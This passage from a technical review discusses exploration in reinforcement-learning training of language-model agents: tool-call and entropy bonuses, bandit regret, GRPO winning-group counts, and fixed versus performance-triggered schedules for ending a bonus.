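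They attribute the joint rise to information from the tools, but they didn't run the same training without tools. Thirty-two attempts may also be too few to reveal a loss. In Zhou's experiment, the trained model was still ahead after 64 attempts (60.8% against 57.8%) but was behind after 256.

### More tool calls without more variety

Tool-call counts are just as hard to interpret. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) trained Mini-o3, a 7-billion-parameter model, to answer questions about the three-dimensional layout of a scene, such as which object a man in a photograph is facing. Mini-o3 had already learned to zoom in by cropping part of an image, and it cropped in about 20% of its attempts at the start of this training.

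Kim and colleagues trained the model on 1,200 questions for up to 100 steps under five conditions. One used only the outcome reward, and another used the same reward but banned the tool. The third added a bonus for right answers if the model had cropped at least once. The last two encouraged higher policy entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability over possible actions, one with the tool and one without it. An automatic controller adjusted how strongly they encouraged it.

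The test was 3DSRBench, a set of 5,250 multiple-choice questions, with accuracy averaged over eight attempts at each:

| Training | Accuracy | Attempts that used the tool, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 59.2% | 20% → 2% |
| Tool banned | 58.1% | 0% → 0% |
| Bonus for tool use | 59.9% | 20% → 100% |
| Higher entropy | 62.9% | 20% → 3% |
| Higher entropy, tool banned | 57.8% | 0% → 0% |

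The final tool-use rates don't track accuracy. Two models ended with rates of 2% and 3%, but their accuracy differed by 3.7 points. The model that used the tool on every attempt was only 0.7 points more accurate than one that had almost stopped using it.

Encouraging entropy helped only when the model could crop. Kim and colleagues therefore describe the cropping tool as scaffolding, meaning that early crops help the model learn to reason about a scene and it can later answer without them. Encouraging entropy only early in training kept most of the gain, which fits this account.

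To find out why the bonus achieved so little, they compared the crops that different models made. At step 40, they ran 50 attempts at each training question and measured the overlap between pairs of crops:

**overlap = area inside both crops / area inside at least one of them**

Overlap between crops is scored from 0 for separate crops to 1 for identical ones. The average was 0.554 with only the outcome reward and 0.557 with the bonus, although the bonus produced about three times as many crops. At either average, a typical pair of equal-sized crops shares about 71% of its area. With higher entropy, the average was 0.494, or about 66% of the area. In one example, the ordinary model kept cropping around a man's upper body, while the model with higher entropy also looked at the stroller that the question was about.

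Kim and colleagues conclude that the extra crops did not cover more of the image. Their measure is an average over pairs, which shows that the crops were no more spread out but doesn't give the total area covered. A separate image-matching score was nearly the same in all three conditions, so the more varied crops hadn't drifted away from the objects in the question.

They also measured how repetitive the model's reasoning was before it cropped:

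**phrase diversity = number of different n-word phrases / total number of n-word phrases**

For example, "look at the man look at the man" contains six three-word phrases, four of them different, which gives 0.67. Using phrases of three to six tokens (words or parts of words), they found that diversity fell during training both with the outcome reward alone and with the bonus, but stayed higher when they encouraged entropy. This is partly expected, because encouraging entropy directly encourages more varied wording, so the crop measure is better evidence that the model explored the image more widely.

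The gain also carried over to CV-Bench-3D, another test of depth perception. Mini-o3 scored 77.6% before the training, 76.7% after training with the outcome reward alone, 74.5% with the bonus and 78.8% with higher entropy.

Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a different system, OpenThinkIMG, to answer questions about radiology images with tools that could read text, detect objects and outline regions. Accuracy was 46.34% with the outcome reward alone, 47.23% with a tool bonus and 48.78% with higher entropy. With the bonus, the system again used tools in nearly every attempt, while tool use fell in the other two conditions. If they used the standard test set of 451 questions, these percentages correspond to 209, 213 and 220 correct answers, so the replication is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

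The main study has similar limits. It used one model and a small training set, and Kim and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the differences of about one point could be due to chance. The 62.9% is also the best score during training, which tends to overstate performance when accuracy fluctuates. Another language model identified the option each answer chose, and people disagreed with it on 2.3% of a sample from the outcome-only condition, 6.25% with the bonus and 5.5% with higher entropy. These errors make the bonus's 0.7-point advantage especially uncertain. The 3.7-point gain from entropy is more convincing, but repeated runs are still needed to confirm it.

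The total number of tool calls also does not show changes in which tools a model uses. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), reinforcement learning reduced general-purpose shell commands from 22.6% to 13.9% of an agent's calls and increased its use of specialised tools. The agent's attempts became slightly shorter, so someone who looked only at the number of calls might conclude it was exploring less.

### When more calls go with higher scores

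Other agents do better when they call tools more often. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to answer questions by searching the web and opening pages. It reports that such agents often stop after too few searches and rarely open the pages they find.

To remedy this, Zeng and colleagues changed how the agent used tools before reinforcement learning began. A program wrote random plans of three to eight tool calls, such as two searches followed by a page visit. A larger model then answered training questions with a plan in its prompt and a short cue before each step, such as a suggestion to search again. This model made 1.4 tool calls per question with an ordinary prompt, 2.05 with a plan, and 4.36 with a plan and cues. They kept only the attempts with correct answers, trained the agent to imitate them, and then used reinforcement learning to reward it for correct,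 properly formatted answers.

They compared this agent with one that had started from ordinary examples and one that had started from none. Across seven benchmarks and four stages of training, the methods that made more tool calls also scored higher. Their 8-billion-parameter agent averaged 0.580, against 0.547 for the best earlier method they tested. All three agents made more calls during training, but the other two never caught up with the first in calls or score.

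Yu and colleagues found the opposite relationship when models solved problems with code. Their strongest models reasoned longer before each call and made fewer calls, more than 70% of which succeeded. The weaker models called the interpreter more often, reasoned less before each call, and had more calls fail. The strong models made fewer calls even though their reward included the bonus for each call.

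But fewer calls weren't always a sign of good judgement. When Yu and colleagues started from a model already trained to reason at length, its use of the interpreter fell to almost nothing. When they first showed the model examples of tool use, it did call the interpreter, but it ended up only about as accurate as a model that hadn't been trained to reason at length.

### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from the task. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent may need one search for the director's name and another for the nationality, and it can't learn to work out a fact it has never seen. When the question is about a photograph, the model sees the whole image from the start and a crop only enlarges part of it, so the model can learn to manage without cropping.

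The benefit of more exploration also depends on what an agent already does. An agent that usually stops after one or two searches could benefit from searching more, but a model that already runs many faulty programs would gain more from making each one work.

The comparisons by Zeng and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues are also mostly correlational. In Zeng and colleagues' results, agents at later stages of training made more calls but had also had more practice, and the agents had learned from different examples. In Yu and colleagues' results, weak models may have made frequent calls because their programs crashed and they had to try again.

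Experiments that deliberately change tool use are more informative. Kim and colleagues' bonus raised tool use to 100% and gained 0.7 points. Zeng and colleagues cut the maximum number of tool-calling turns from eight to six, and the score on questions that combine several facts fell from 0.650 to 0.624. These results are compatible, because an agent can do worse when it can't make a call it needs, even if pushing it to make extra calls helps little.

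Variety may also matter more than the number of calls in web research. Zeng and colleagues' random plans increased both, so their main comparison can't separate the two effects. But when they made the agent's attempts during training less random and kept the limit at eight turns, the same score fell to 0.592, a drop more than twice as large as the one caused by the lower limit. They give only one score for each version, and the less random attempts may also have contained fewer calls.

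## Why ending exploration early can fix a worse policy in place

Suppose a model can solve problems in text, which works 50% of the time, or with code, which works 60% of the time, but neither rate is known at the start. It tries each method five times, keeps the one that solved more problems (choosing at random if they tie), and never uses the other again. A choice between two options with unknown payoffs is called a two-armed bandit, after the slot machine, and this strategy is called explore-then-commit.

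The model ends up with text, the worse method, 38% of the time. Text solves more of its five problems than code does in 26% of cases, and the two methods tie in another 24%, with half of those ties going to text. The mistake is then permanent, because a model that has stopped trying code gets no more evidence about it.

Every later attempt with text costs 0.1 solved problems on average. Regret is the total shortfall compared with always using the better method, and with a fixed number of tries it eventually grows in proportion to the number of attempts:

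| Tries of each method | Chance of settling on text | Expected regret over 10,000 attempts | Expected regret over 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38% | 380 | 3,800 |
| 50 | 16% | 160 | 1,600 |
| 200 | 2% | 41 | 240 |
| 500 | 0.07% | 51 | 57 |

Exploring also means solving fewer problems while the model tries the worse method. If it tries each method 500 times, the attempts with text lose it 50 solved problems. That is slightly too much exploration if the model will make 10,000 attempts, but well worth it if it will make 100,000.

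If the agent explores for longer when it has more attempts to make, regret can grow with only the logarithm of the number of attempts. Committing is still wasteful. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, prove that exploring and then committing is necessarily suboptimal for two options whose rewards follow a bell curve, even if the agent uses its results to decide when to stop. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) gives lower bounds for an agent that knows the gap Δ between the two options but not which is better. If rewards have a variance of 1, regret after a large number of attempts T is at least:

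- log T / (2Δ) for any agent that learns reliably, including one that never commits
- log T / Δ for an agent that commits once its results look clear enough
- 4 log T / Δ for an agent that fixes the number of tries in advance.

An agent that commits to one policy and stops exploring can't undo a mistake, so it has to be almost certain before it commits. If it keeps comparing policies, it can favour the one that is probably best sooner and switch later if needed.

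### Exploring for ever, but less and less

In longer tasks, the agent faces a choice like this in every state. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, set out two conditions for exploration that fades without stopping too soon:

- The agent tries every action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often.
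- In the limit, it always chooses the action that it currently estimates to be best.

They call this "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", or GLIE. They prove that SARSA(0), an algorithm that learns from the actions the agent actually takes, converges to an optimal policy under these conditions. The proof also requires a separate stored value for each action in each state, and learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace. An agent that always takes the action it thinks best is not guaranteed to reach an optimal policy, because it may never try the others enough.

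One schedule that satisfies both conditions is to act at random with probability c/n on the nth visit to a state, where c is between 0 and 1. With c = 0.5, the agent makes about 3.7 random choices in its first 1,000 visits and 7.2 in its first million. The total rises slowly, but it has no upper limit. If the probability were 0.5/n² instead, it would also fall to zero, but the expected total would never exceed 0.82, so the agent might never try some actions.

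The guarantee therefore offers little practical help to someone training a language model. It doesn't cover neural networks, and seven random choices in a million visits is far too slow a rate of exploration for a training run of a few hundred steps. But it shows that the total amount of exploration matters, and that even a schedule that looks gradual can provide too little.

### How a weak strategy runs out of practice

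Trying an option in a bandit doesn't change it, but a model gets better at a strategy by practising it. A strategy that is worse now can therefore be the better one to learn. In the invented example from the first section, the model solved half the problems with text and a fifth with code, but with practice it could have solved four-fifths with code.

Suppose the model makes 1,000 attempts per training step and starts by using code in a fifth of them. Early comparisons favour text, so the share of code halves every 50 steps. Even if training never ended, the model would make only about 14,500 coding attempts in total. It would therefore never become better at code than at text if that took 20,000 coding attempts.

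An exploration bonus that holds the share at a fifth for the first 50 steps adds 10,000 attempts, which is enough. One that ends after 20 steps adds only 4,000, and code dies out at 18,500 attempts, not far short of paying off. (In practice the decline would slow as code improved, so the threshold would be less sharp.)

A strategy that has become rare also recovers slowly, even if it is already the better one. In the simplest policy-gradient model, a single parameter sets how often the agent picks one strategy over the other, and the average push on that parameter is proportional to:

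**share × (1 − share) × difference in success rate**

The push towards a better strategy is about five times weaker when its share of attempts is 5% than when it is 50%, and about fifty times weaker at 0.5%. The formula gives only the average push. In GRPO, a group in which every attempt fails doesn't change the policy. A group of text attempts with mixed results changes it, but provides no information about code. Training reinforces the use of code only when a code attempt succeeds in a group where other attempts fail.

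Now suppose that code solves a set of hard problems in 20% of attempts and text almost never solves them. If the model uses code 5% of the time, one attempt in 100 succeeds with code, and the chance of no such success in 400 attempts is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or 2%. If the share of code has fallen to 0.5%, only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds with code, and the chance is 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or 67%. Code is better than text by the same margin in both cases, but in the second the model will probably make 400 attempts without producing any evidence of that.

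### Counting winning groups

A single win is usually too little to change a policy. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how many wins are needed, using a text puzzle that let them control how rare the right action was. The player has to open a locked chest with a key or a hammer. For 95% of chests the key is the right tool, though it fails one time in five by chance. For the other 5%, the key never works and the hammer does. After the key fails once, the chance that the chest needs the hammer is 21%, and after it fails twice, 57%. Switching is the better choice when that chance is above 44%, so the player should use the hammer after the key fails twice. The game has nine such rules, each with its own obstacle and usual tool.

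The researchers trained small language models from scratch on nine million written-out games. They varied the games so that, after two failures, some models switched tools as often as once in 23 decisions and others as rarely as once in 23,000. They then trained each model by GRPO for 200 steps of 512 attempts each, with a reward of 1 for solving the puzzle and no exploration bonus.

When the games had shown the switch from the key to the hammer once in 23 decisions, 9 out of 10 runs with groups of 4 learned to switch. When the games had shown it once in 232 decisions or less often, none of 90 runs did. Training made these models worse because it kept rewarding the key, which usually works, and reduced the small probability they had given to the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

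In 138 of 210 runs, the model did not learn to switch tools on any of the nine rules. It learned to switch on all nine in 53 runs and on some of them in the other 19. The models that learned to switch seem to have learned a general habit of trying the other tool after a failure. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points.

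Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that they could predict which runs would succeed from the number of groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins. If q is the untrained model's chance of doing this in one attempt, and each group has N attempts, then:

**expected winning groups = the sum, over all groups, of 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ**

One in ten runs learned to switch at about 10 winning groups, half at about 35, and nine in ten at about 80.

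The number of winning attempts predicted success less well, because a second win in the same group adds little. With 102,400 attempts in both cases, 9 of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256. Repeating a problem does help, because each repeat creates a new group. When the researchers kept the number of groups the same but showed each problem 32 times instead of once, the number of successful runs rose from 6 of 10 to all 10.

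With groups of eight, the two cases from before look like this:

| Share of attempts that use code | Chance of no win with code in 400 attempts | Groups that contain a win with code | Groups needed for 35 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 7.7% | about 450 |
| 0.5% | 67% | 0.8% | about 4,400 |

Even at a share of 5%, 400 attempts make only 50 groups, and about four of them contain a win. If the curve from the puzzle applied here, code would almost certainly succeed at least once, but the model would have only about a 2% chance of learning to use it.

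The largest puzzle model has 85 million parameters, while most of the language models discussed so far have billions, and the games use a vocabulary of only 108 words. The figure of 35 also depends on the training method. A lower learning rate and a simpler optimiser each made it two to three times higher, and a strong KL penalty raised it by about half. The same figure should not be expected in another setting. Counting winning groups is more likely to work elsewhere, because it follows from how GRPO computes advantages, and it gave the best predictions in all 13 versions of the training method.

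The experiments also show that a failed run can sometimes recover with more training. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues gave models that had seen the switch once in 232 decisions four or eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned it, close to the 15.1 they had predicted. They also continued training from failed runs for 1,400 more steps, and 21 of 30 then succeeded, compared with 9 of 10 that started afresh with the same number of steps, though this difference could be due to chance. So a worse policy may not be permanent if the developer can keep training, but escaping it may take many times the original budget. For a switch ten times rarer still, the formula gives about 40 times the budget for even odds of learning it.

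This result helps clarify the dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new. In the puzzle, the same algorithm taught the model a new habit when there were enough wins, but only strengthened existing habits when there were too few.

### How many attempts a hard problem needs

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Knapsack RL*, worked out how many attempts a single problem needs before GRPO can learn from it. If the model solves the problem with probability p, the average number of attempts until it has produced both a right and a wrong answer is:

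**1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1**

The average number of attempts needed to get a mixed group is 3 when p is 0.5 and 100 when p is 0.01. The number varies widely, so a 90% chance of a mixed group requires 229 attempts at p = 0.01 and about 2,300 at p = 0.001. Developers commonly make eight attempts per problem, which Li and colleagues find is enough only when p is between roughly 0.1 and 0.9.

When a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics with groups of eight attempts, the share of groups in which every attempt failed peaked near 95% early in training and was still around 20% late in training. No more than 60% of the attempts affected the model at any point. Some developers discard problems that never produce a group with both successes and failures. This saves computation but also removes the problems where a new strategy could matter most.

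Their alternative is to take attempts away from easy problems and spend them on harder ones, up to 93 on a single problem, without raising the total. The method treats the attempts as a budget and estimates what each problem would return:

**value = chance of a mixed group × p(1 − p)²**

As a result, the share of attempts that affected the model rose by 20 to 40%, and average scores rose by about 2 to 4 points. Li and colleagues estimate that an even split would need twice the computation to match these results.

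The method would not necessarily bring back a strategy that has become rare. The value approaches zero as p does, and it is highest for problems the model already solves about a third of the time. More importantly, p is the success rate on the problem across all strategies combined. If the model solves a problem half the time using text, nearly every group contains both successes and failures, so the problem appears to need few attempts even if the model has never properly tried code on it.

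Large groups did badly in the puzzle results, but that doesn't rule out spending many attempts on one problem when wins are rare. If one attempt in 1,000 wins, a single group of 256 has a 23% chance of containing a win, which is close to the 0.26 winning groups expected from 32 groups of eight. If one attempt in 100 wins, the large group can still count as only one winning group, while the small groups are expected to include about 2.5.

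### Evidence from larger models

Three experiments on language-model agents come closer to the question of what happens when exploration ends too soon.

The first, in *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins*, concerns self-imitation, where a model trains again on its own successful attempts. When Qin and colleagues applied this at full strength from the start to their 32-billion-parameter model, its policy entropy collapsed. The model had only a few successes to copy and was still struggling to call the interpreter, so copying them held back its shift from text to code. The researchers describe the resulting loss of exploration as irreversible.

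Qin and colleagues now start the weight on self-imitation at zero and raise it to 1 along half a cosine wave. For mathematics tasks, the rise takes all 300 training steps, so the weight is 0.07 at step 50 and 0.5 at step 150. For a new task, they suggest starting with a rise that lasts the whole run. With this schedule, entropy did not collapse and accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose steadily. However, they also stopped the model from learning from some of the tokens whose probability rises fastest with reward, which also protects entropy. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from phasing in self-imitation gradually.

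Kim and colleagues tested timing more directly with their image-cropping model. They encouraged higher entropy for only the first 60 of up to 100 training steps, then switched the encouragement off:

| Encouragement of entropy | Accuracy on 3DSRBench |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| First 60 steps only | 62.5% |
| Throughout | 62.9% |

Encouraging entropy in only the first 60 steps produced 3.3 of the 3.7 points, and the gain lasted after the encouragement ended. This fits the idea that early exploration determines which policy the model settles on. It also means that ending exploration does little harm once it has had this effect. The experiment doesn't show how early is too early to stop, because it tested nothing between 0 and 60 steps. It also didn't test encouraging entropy only in the last 40 steps, which would have shown whether the early steps mattered more than later ones.

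In the third experiment, described in *When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) studied why agents' policies converge early. Most agents write out some reasoning before each action. Once an agent has written that it needs to go to the fridge, its next action is almost settled. Zhang and Zhang found that the entropy of the action alone was lower when the model reasoned first. An agent can therefore reason differently in each of eight attempts and still try the same thing.

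Their remedy has two stages. The model first learns to act and then explain the action, with extra randomness at the words that decide between actions. It then returns to reasoning before it acts. These are the success rates after training:

| Model and task | GRPO | GRPO with entropy encouraged | Two stages | GRPO with no reasoning at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, ALFWorld | 73% | 78% | 83% | 83.6% |
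| 7B, ALFWorld | 78% | 82% | 86% | 86.8% |
| 1.5B, WebShop | 57% | 60% | 64% | 62.8% |
| 7B, WebShop | 65% | 66% | 69% | 72.9% |

When Zhang and Zhang left out the first stage, the smaller model's success rate on ALFWorld fell from 83% to 73%. This matches the rate for ordinary GRPO, since only ordinary training is left.

In the last column, which comes from a separate comparison in the same paper, an agent that never reasoned did slightly better than the two-stage agent in three of the four cases. This supports the claim that reasoning narrows exploration during training, but it weakens the case that a first stage of exploration makes the later policy better. Reasoning may not have been very useful in these two environments. Zhang and Zhang keep the second stage because they consider reasoning important for robustness.

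Models can also commit early when they are being used rather than trained. In *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), one task is to find the highest reward in a tree by uncovering one node at a time. Some branches start with high rewards but level off, while others start low and rise steadily to the highest rewards. GPT-5 found a reward worth 58% of the maximum with 36 moves and 77% with 60 moves. A few lines of code that picked nodes at random, with a preference for promising branches, reached 94% and 97%.

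Splitting the same number of moves between several independent runs improved the models' results, although JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that this can't beat the best possible single run. This is probably because the models' single runs get stuck. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may explore better. But if a model tends to stay on the first branch that gives a reward, then during training it will also rarely try strategies whose rewards start low and improve.

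### When the current strategy is already the best

All of this assumes that a better strategy exists. If none does, training should reduce the probability of the alternatives. In the puzzle world, models already exposed to plenty of switching gave the hammer a 22% probability after the key had failed once, when switching is still the worse choice. Training cut this to 10%. After two failures, when switching is the better choice, training raised the hammer's probability from 56% to 77%. Narrowing the policy was correct in the first case, and a bonus for trying the hammer would have worked against it.

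Exploration that never fades can change which policy is best. Singh and colleagues give an example with three states, in which one action leads towards a state where a wrong move loses reward. If the agent never acts at random, that action is worth 75.8 and the safer one 74.9. If half its actions are random, the safer action is worth more, at 58.8 against 58.6. Most of the drop in value comes from the random actions themselves, but the agent also learns to avoid a route that would be best without them.

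Qin and colleagues suggest ending the tool-call bonus almost immediately for a model that already uses its tools well. More exploration also doesn't help if the model can't reach any useful behavior. For example, when Kim and colleagues banned the cropping tool, encouraging entropy did not improve accuracy.

How much exploration is worthwhile depends on how likely a better strategy is and how long the model will benefit from it. In the example where a bonus kept code at a fifth of attempts for 50 steps, the model made 10,000 coding attempts at a success rate of 20% instead of 50%, so it solved about 3,000 fewer problems. If code's success rate then rises to 80%, the model solves 300 more problems per step than it would with text and makes up the loss in 10 steps. If there is only a one-in-twenty chance that code will ever reach 80%, the expected gain is 15 problems per step, and breaking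 even takes 200 steps of further training or use. If code can never get past 20%, the model never makes up the loss.

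## Ending the bonus by the clock or by measured performance

A developer who adds an exploration bonus also has to decide when to remove it. The simplest way is to fix the schedule before training starts, so that the bonus fades or stops at a certain step regardless of what the agent has learned. This requires guessing how fast the agent will learn. A performance-triggered schedule instead fades or stops the bonus based on measured performance, such as the agent's success rate.

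### Fading on a fixed schedule

The weight on the tool-call reward in *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* falls along half a cosine wave. At step t of a decay that lasts T steps, it is:

**μ = ½ × (1 + cos(π × t / T))**

With T at 200, as in the paper, the cosine keeps the bonus strong for longer than a straight line would and then cuts it faster. The table adds a sudden stop at step 100, which would pay the same total if the agent's behaviour never changed:

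| Schedule | Weight at step 50 | Step 100 | Step 150 | Share of the total paid by step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine over 200 steps | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 82% |
| Straight line over 200 steps | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Full strength, then a sudden stop | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Qin and colleagues argue that a bonus that fades too soon gives the model too little encouragement to learn the tool, while one that lasts too long interferes with the outcome reward and keeps training from settling. They think a decay over 100 to 200 steps is usually enough, and recommend a longer one for a tool that is hard to master, for example because each call has many fields to fill in.

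They also suggest starting with a decay as long as the whole training run, which is hard to reconcile with their warning. In a 300-step run, the weight would still be 0.25 at step 200, when their own schedule has reached zero. The advice is consistent only if the long decay is a first trial, which the developer shortens if the model starts making pointless calls.

They examined the decay length on WebShop, the simulated shop, with a 7-billion-parameter model. The result is a poor guide for a tool such as a code interpreter, because an agent in WebShop can't fall back on text.

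Lowering the bonus's weight gradually can also fail to reduce its effect gradually, because standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. The four failed attempts in the section on tool-call rewards made 0, 2, 4 and 10 calls, and at full weight their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. At 1% of full weight, the differences between the rewards are a hundred times smaller, but so is the standard deviation, so the advantages are practically the same. In groups like this, the bonus keeps its full effect until the weight is almost exactly zero. Qin and colleagues leave out the division, so their bonus fades as intended.

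Older reinforcement-learning agents often explored by acting at random with a small probability, ε, and otherwise taking the action they estimated to be best. *Reannealing of Decaying Exploration Based On Heuristic Measure in Deep Q-Network* (2020) notes that a constant ε makes regret grow in proportion to the number of attempts, because the agent keeps acting at random after it has found the best policy. With two options that differ by 0.1 in success rate and ε at 0.1, half the random choices are wrong, which means 500 fewer solved problems in every 100,000 attempts. The same paper adds that an efficient decay schedule is often hard to derive. *TempoRL* (2021) compared schedules on small navigation tasks and found that a linear decay explored too much and a logarithmic one too little, and that both hurt performance.

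### Stopping suddenly

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, compared four schedules for a bonus in language-model training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same set of mathematics problems that Qin and colleagues used, but without tools. Their bonus rewards answers that the model itself finds surprising:

**bonus = −(average logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token it wrote)**

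The bonus is 0.11 if the model gave every token a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if it gave every token a probability of 0.5. Rewarding unlikely answers could encourage nonsense, so Dai and colleagues cap the bonus at a fraction of the outcome reward. For example, if a wrong answer scores −1, its total reward stays negative however unlikely the answer is.

The average below covers single-attempt accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems:

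| Schedule | Average accuracy | Pass@16 on the 2024 AIME |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2% | 41.9% |
| Bonus that never fades | 48.2% | 39.0% |
| Linear decay | 48.7% | 40.4% |
| Cosine decay | 49.7% | 44.9% |
| Strong bonus, then a sudden stop | 50.6% | 48.5% |

The permanent bonus, which rewarded surprise throughout training, produced no gain on average. It also lowered pass@16 on all three competitions for which Dai and colleagues report it, meaning the model solved fewer problems when given 16 attempts at each. They also report that the model's entropy kept fluctuating.

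They attribute the sudden stop's success to its strong early phase, and suggest that the linear and cosine decays weakened the bonus too soon. Dividing by the standard deviation may also have contributed. Their version of GRPO does this, so in groups where every answer was right, the two gradual decays could have kept distorting the updates until almost the end of the schedule.

The evidence that a sudden stop beats a cosine decay is thin. The sudden stop scored 0.9 points higher, with only one score for each schedule. Its largest lead on any of the four sets was 1.8 points on the 2025 AIME, about half a problem out of 30, and the cosine decay did slightly better on one set. The paper's two tables also differ by about two points on some pass@16 figures for what appear to be the same models. The sudden stop's lead over a permanent bonus is larger, at 2.4 points, and all three decays outscored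 the permanent bonus.

By contrast, Qin and colleagues argue that the bonus schedule should change smoothly because exploration and exploitation are intertwined. Cutting off a tool-call reward suddenly may be riskier than cutting off a bonus for surprising answers. In the four-attempt example from the first section, removing the tool-call reward would change the advantage of the wrong attempt with six calls from −0.13 to −0.67 in a single step. But neither paper compares a smooth and a sudden end for a tool-call reward.

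Ending the bonus suddenly did little harm in the image-cropping experiment by Kim and colleagues, where encouraging entropy for only the first 60 steps kept most of the gain. Together with the results in *CDE*, this suggests that a strong bonus early in training matters more than a gradual fade at the end. It doesn't show that stopping suddenly itself helps, since a schedule could hold the bonus at full strength for just as long and then fade it.

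### Letting performance decide

A fixed schedule keeps the bonus in place for the same number of steps whether a model learns quickly or slowly. Qin and colleagues used 200 steps for both of their 32-billion-parameter models, although the interpreter helped one from the start and the other did much worse with it. If a model masters the tool in 40 steps, the bonus distorts its training for the other 160, while a model that needs 250 steps loses the bonus before it has learned.

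In an appendix on future work, Qin and colleagues suggest adjusting the schedule by the task completion rate, entropy, the model's uncertainty, or the number of tool calls, which they say often indicates how much the model is exploring. They warn that these metrics may be misleading and that "an early stop of exploration stimulation could lead to suboptimal convergence". The paper doesn't test these adjustments or the warning.

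The idea itself is older. *RBED* (2019), short for reward-based epsilon decay, lowers the rate of random actions only when the agent has earned enough reward. After each episode, the algorithm applies one rule:

**if the last reward is at least the threshold, lower ε and raise the threshold**

For example, ε might start at 1 and fall by 0.05 each time the agent passes a threshold that starts at zero and rises by 10 points after each pass. Exploration would end after the 20th pass, at 190 points. *RBED* presents this as waiting for proof of learning instead of assuming that the agent learns something in every episode. Agents that learn at different speeds then reach the same level of exploitation at similar performance.

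The threshold has to start low because exploration lowers the score. Suppose a task needs 20 correct moves in a row and half of all random moves are wrong. An agent that already knows every correct move, but acts at random 20% of the time, succeeds in only 12% of episodes. It would reach 80% only if it acted at random about 2% of the time, so a trigger fixed at 80% would never fire. A rising threshold avoids this, and so does measuring the agent in separate episodes with the random actions switched off.

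A related experiment compares fixed and adaptive timing for exploration, although it doesn't train a model. *ActiveSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) automatically improves an agent's harness, the prompts, tools and control code around a language model. In each round, a language model uses the record of unresolved failures to choose between working on a known failure and exploring unseen tasks. When the system instead explored every fifth round, the final success rate fell from 59.8% to 55.3% on GAIA2, a test of smartphone assistants, and from 80.0% to 71.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work.

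The adaptive version explored in 44% of rounds in the first half of the GAIA2 run and 20% in the second. Part of its advantage may come from exploring more at the start, which a bonus that fades on a fixed schedule could also achieve. The result also doesn't support using a simple success-rate threshold, because the language model considered which weaknesses remained and how promising it would be to fix them, and a success rate doesn't include that information.

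### False passes from noise

Suppose a policy's true success rate is 70%, and the bonus ends when the policy succeeds in at least 80% of the episodes in a 50-episode test. The policy will pass by luck 7.9% of the time. That may be acceptable for a single test, but over 20 independent tests the chance of at least one false pass is 81%.

Requiring two passes in a row cuts this to at most 12%. There are 19 pairs of neighbouring checks, and each has a 0.079² = 0.6% chance of being two false passes. Another remedy is a confidence bound, which ends the bonus only if the score would be unlikely at a true rate of 80% or less. With 50 episodes and a 5% limit, this takes 45 successes. A stricter rule also delays the end of the bonus for a policy that deserves to pass, such as one with a true rate of 85%:

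| Rule | Policy at 70%: false pass within 20 checks | Policy at 85%: passes at the first opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 50, once | 81% | 88% |
| 40 of 50, twice in a row | at most 12% | 77% |
| 45 of 50, once | 1.4% | 22% |
| 334 of 400, once | almost 0% | about 82% |

Requiring two passes in a row is efficient here, since it uses only 100 episodes. But the calculation assumes that the two tests are independent. If both use the same 50 problems and those problems happen to be easy for the model, a false pass will tend to repeat, so the second test should use new problems.

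The 5% limit also applies only to a single check. A policy with a true success rate of exactly 80% has a 4.8% chance of scoring at least 45 out of 50 on one check, but a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 20 checks. Keeping the chance across all 20 checks below 5% would require 48 successes, which a policy at 85% achieves on only 1.4% of checks. Developers who want to check frequently therefore need larger tests.

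Training already seems to provide many attempts for measuring the success rate, with no extra sampling. In mathematics, Qin and colleagues make 16 attempts at each of 128 problems per step, or 2,048 attempts in total. If these were all independent, the measured success rate would have a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points. But attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. If the model solves four-fifths of the problems 95% of the time and the rest 5% of the time, the standard deviation is 3.2 points, because some batches contain more hard problems than others. A confidence bound that treated the 2,048 attempts as independent would be far too narrow.

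*RBED*'s rule is noisier still, because it depends on a single episode. Suppose an agent averages 100 points with a standard deviation of 30. It beats a threshold of 150 in about 5% of episodes, so it will almost certainly do so at least once in 100. Each lucky episode does limited harm, because ε falls by only one small step and the next threshold is higher, but the rule never raises ε again to undo that step.

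### Averages that hide unsolved tasks

Ending the bonus at a threshold success rate can end it too early, even if the rate is measured accurately. The mixture above averages 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 5% = 77%, so it passes a threshold of 75% although the model almost always fails a fifth of the problems. Those may be the problems that need the new strategy. Measuring over more attempts would not prevent this, because the true average is above the threshold.

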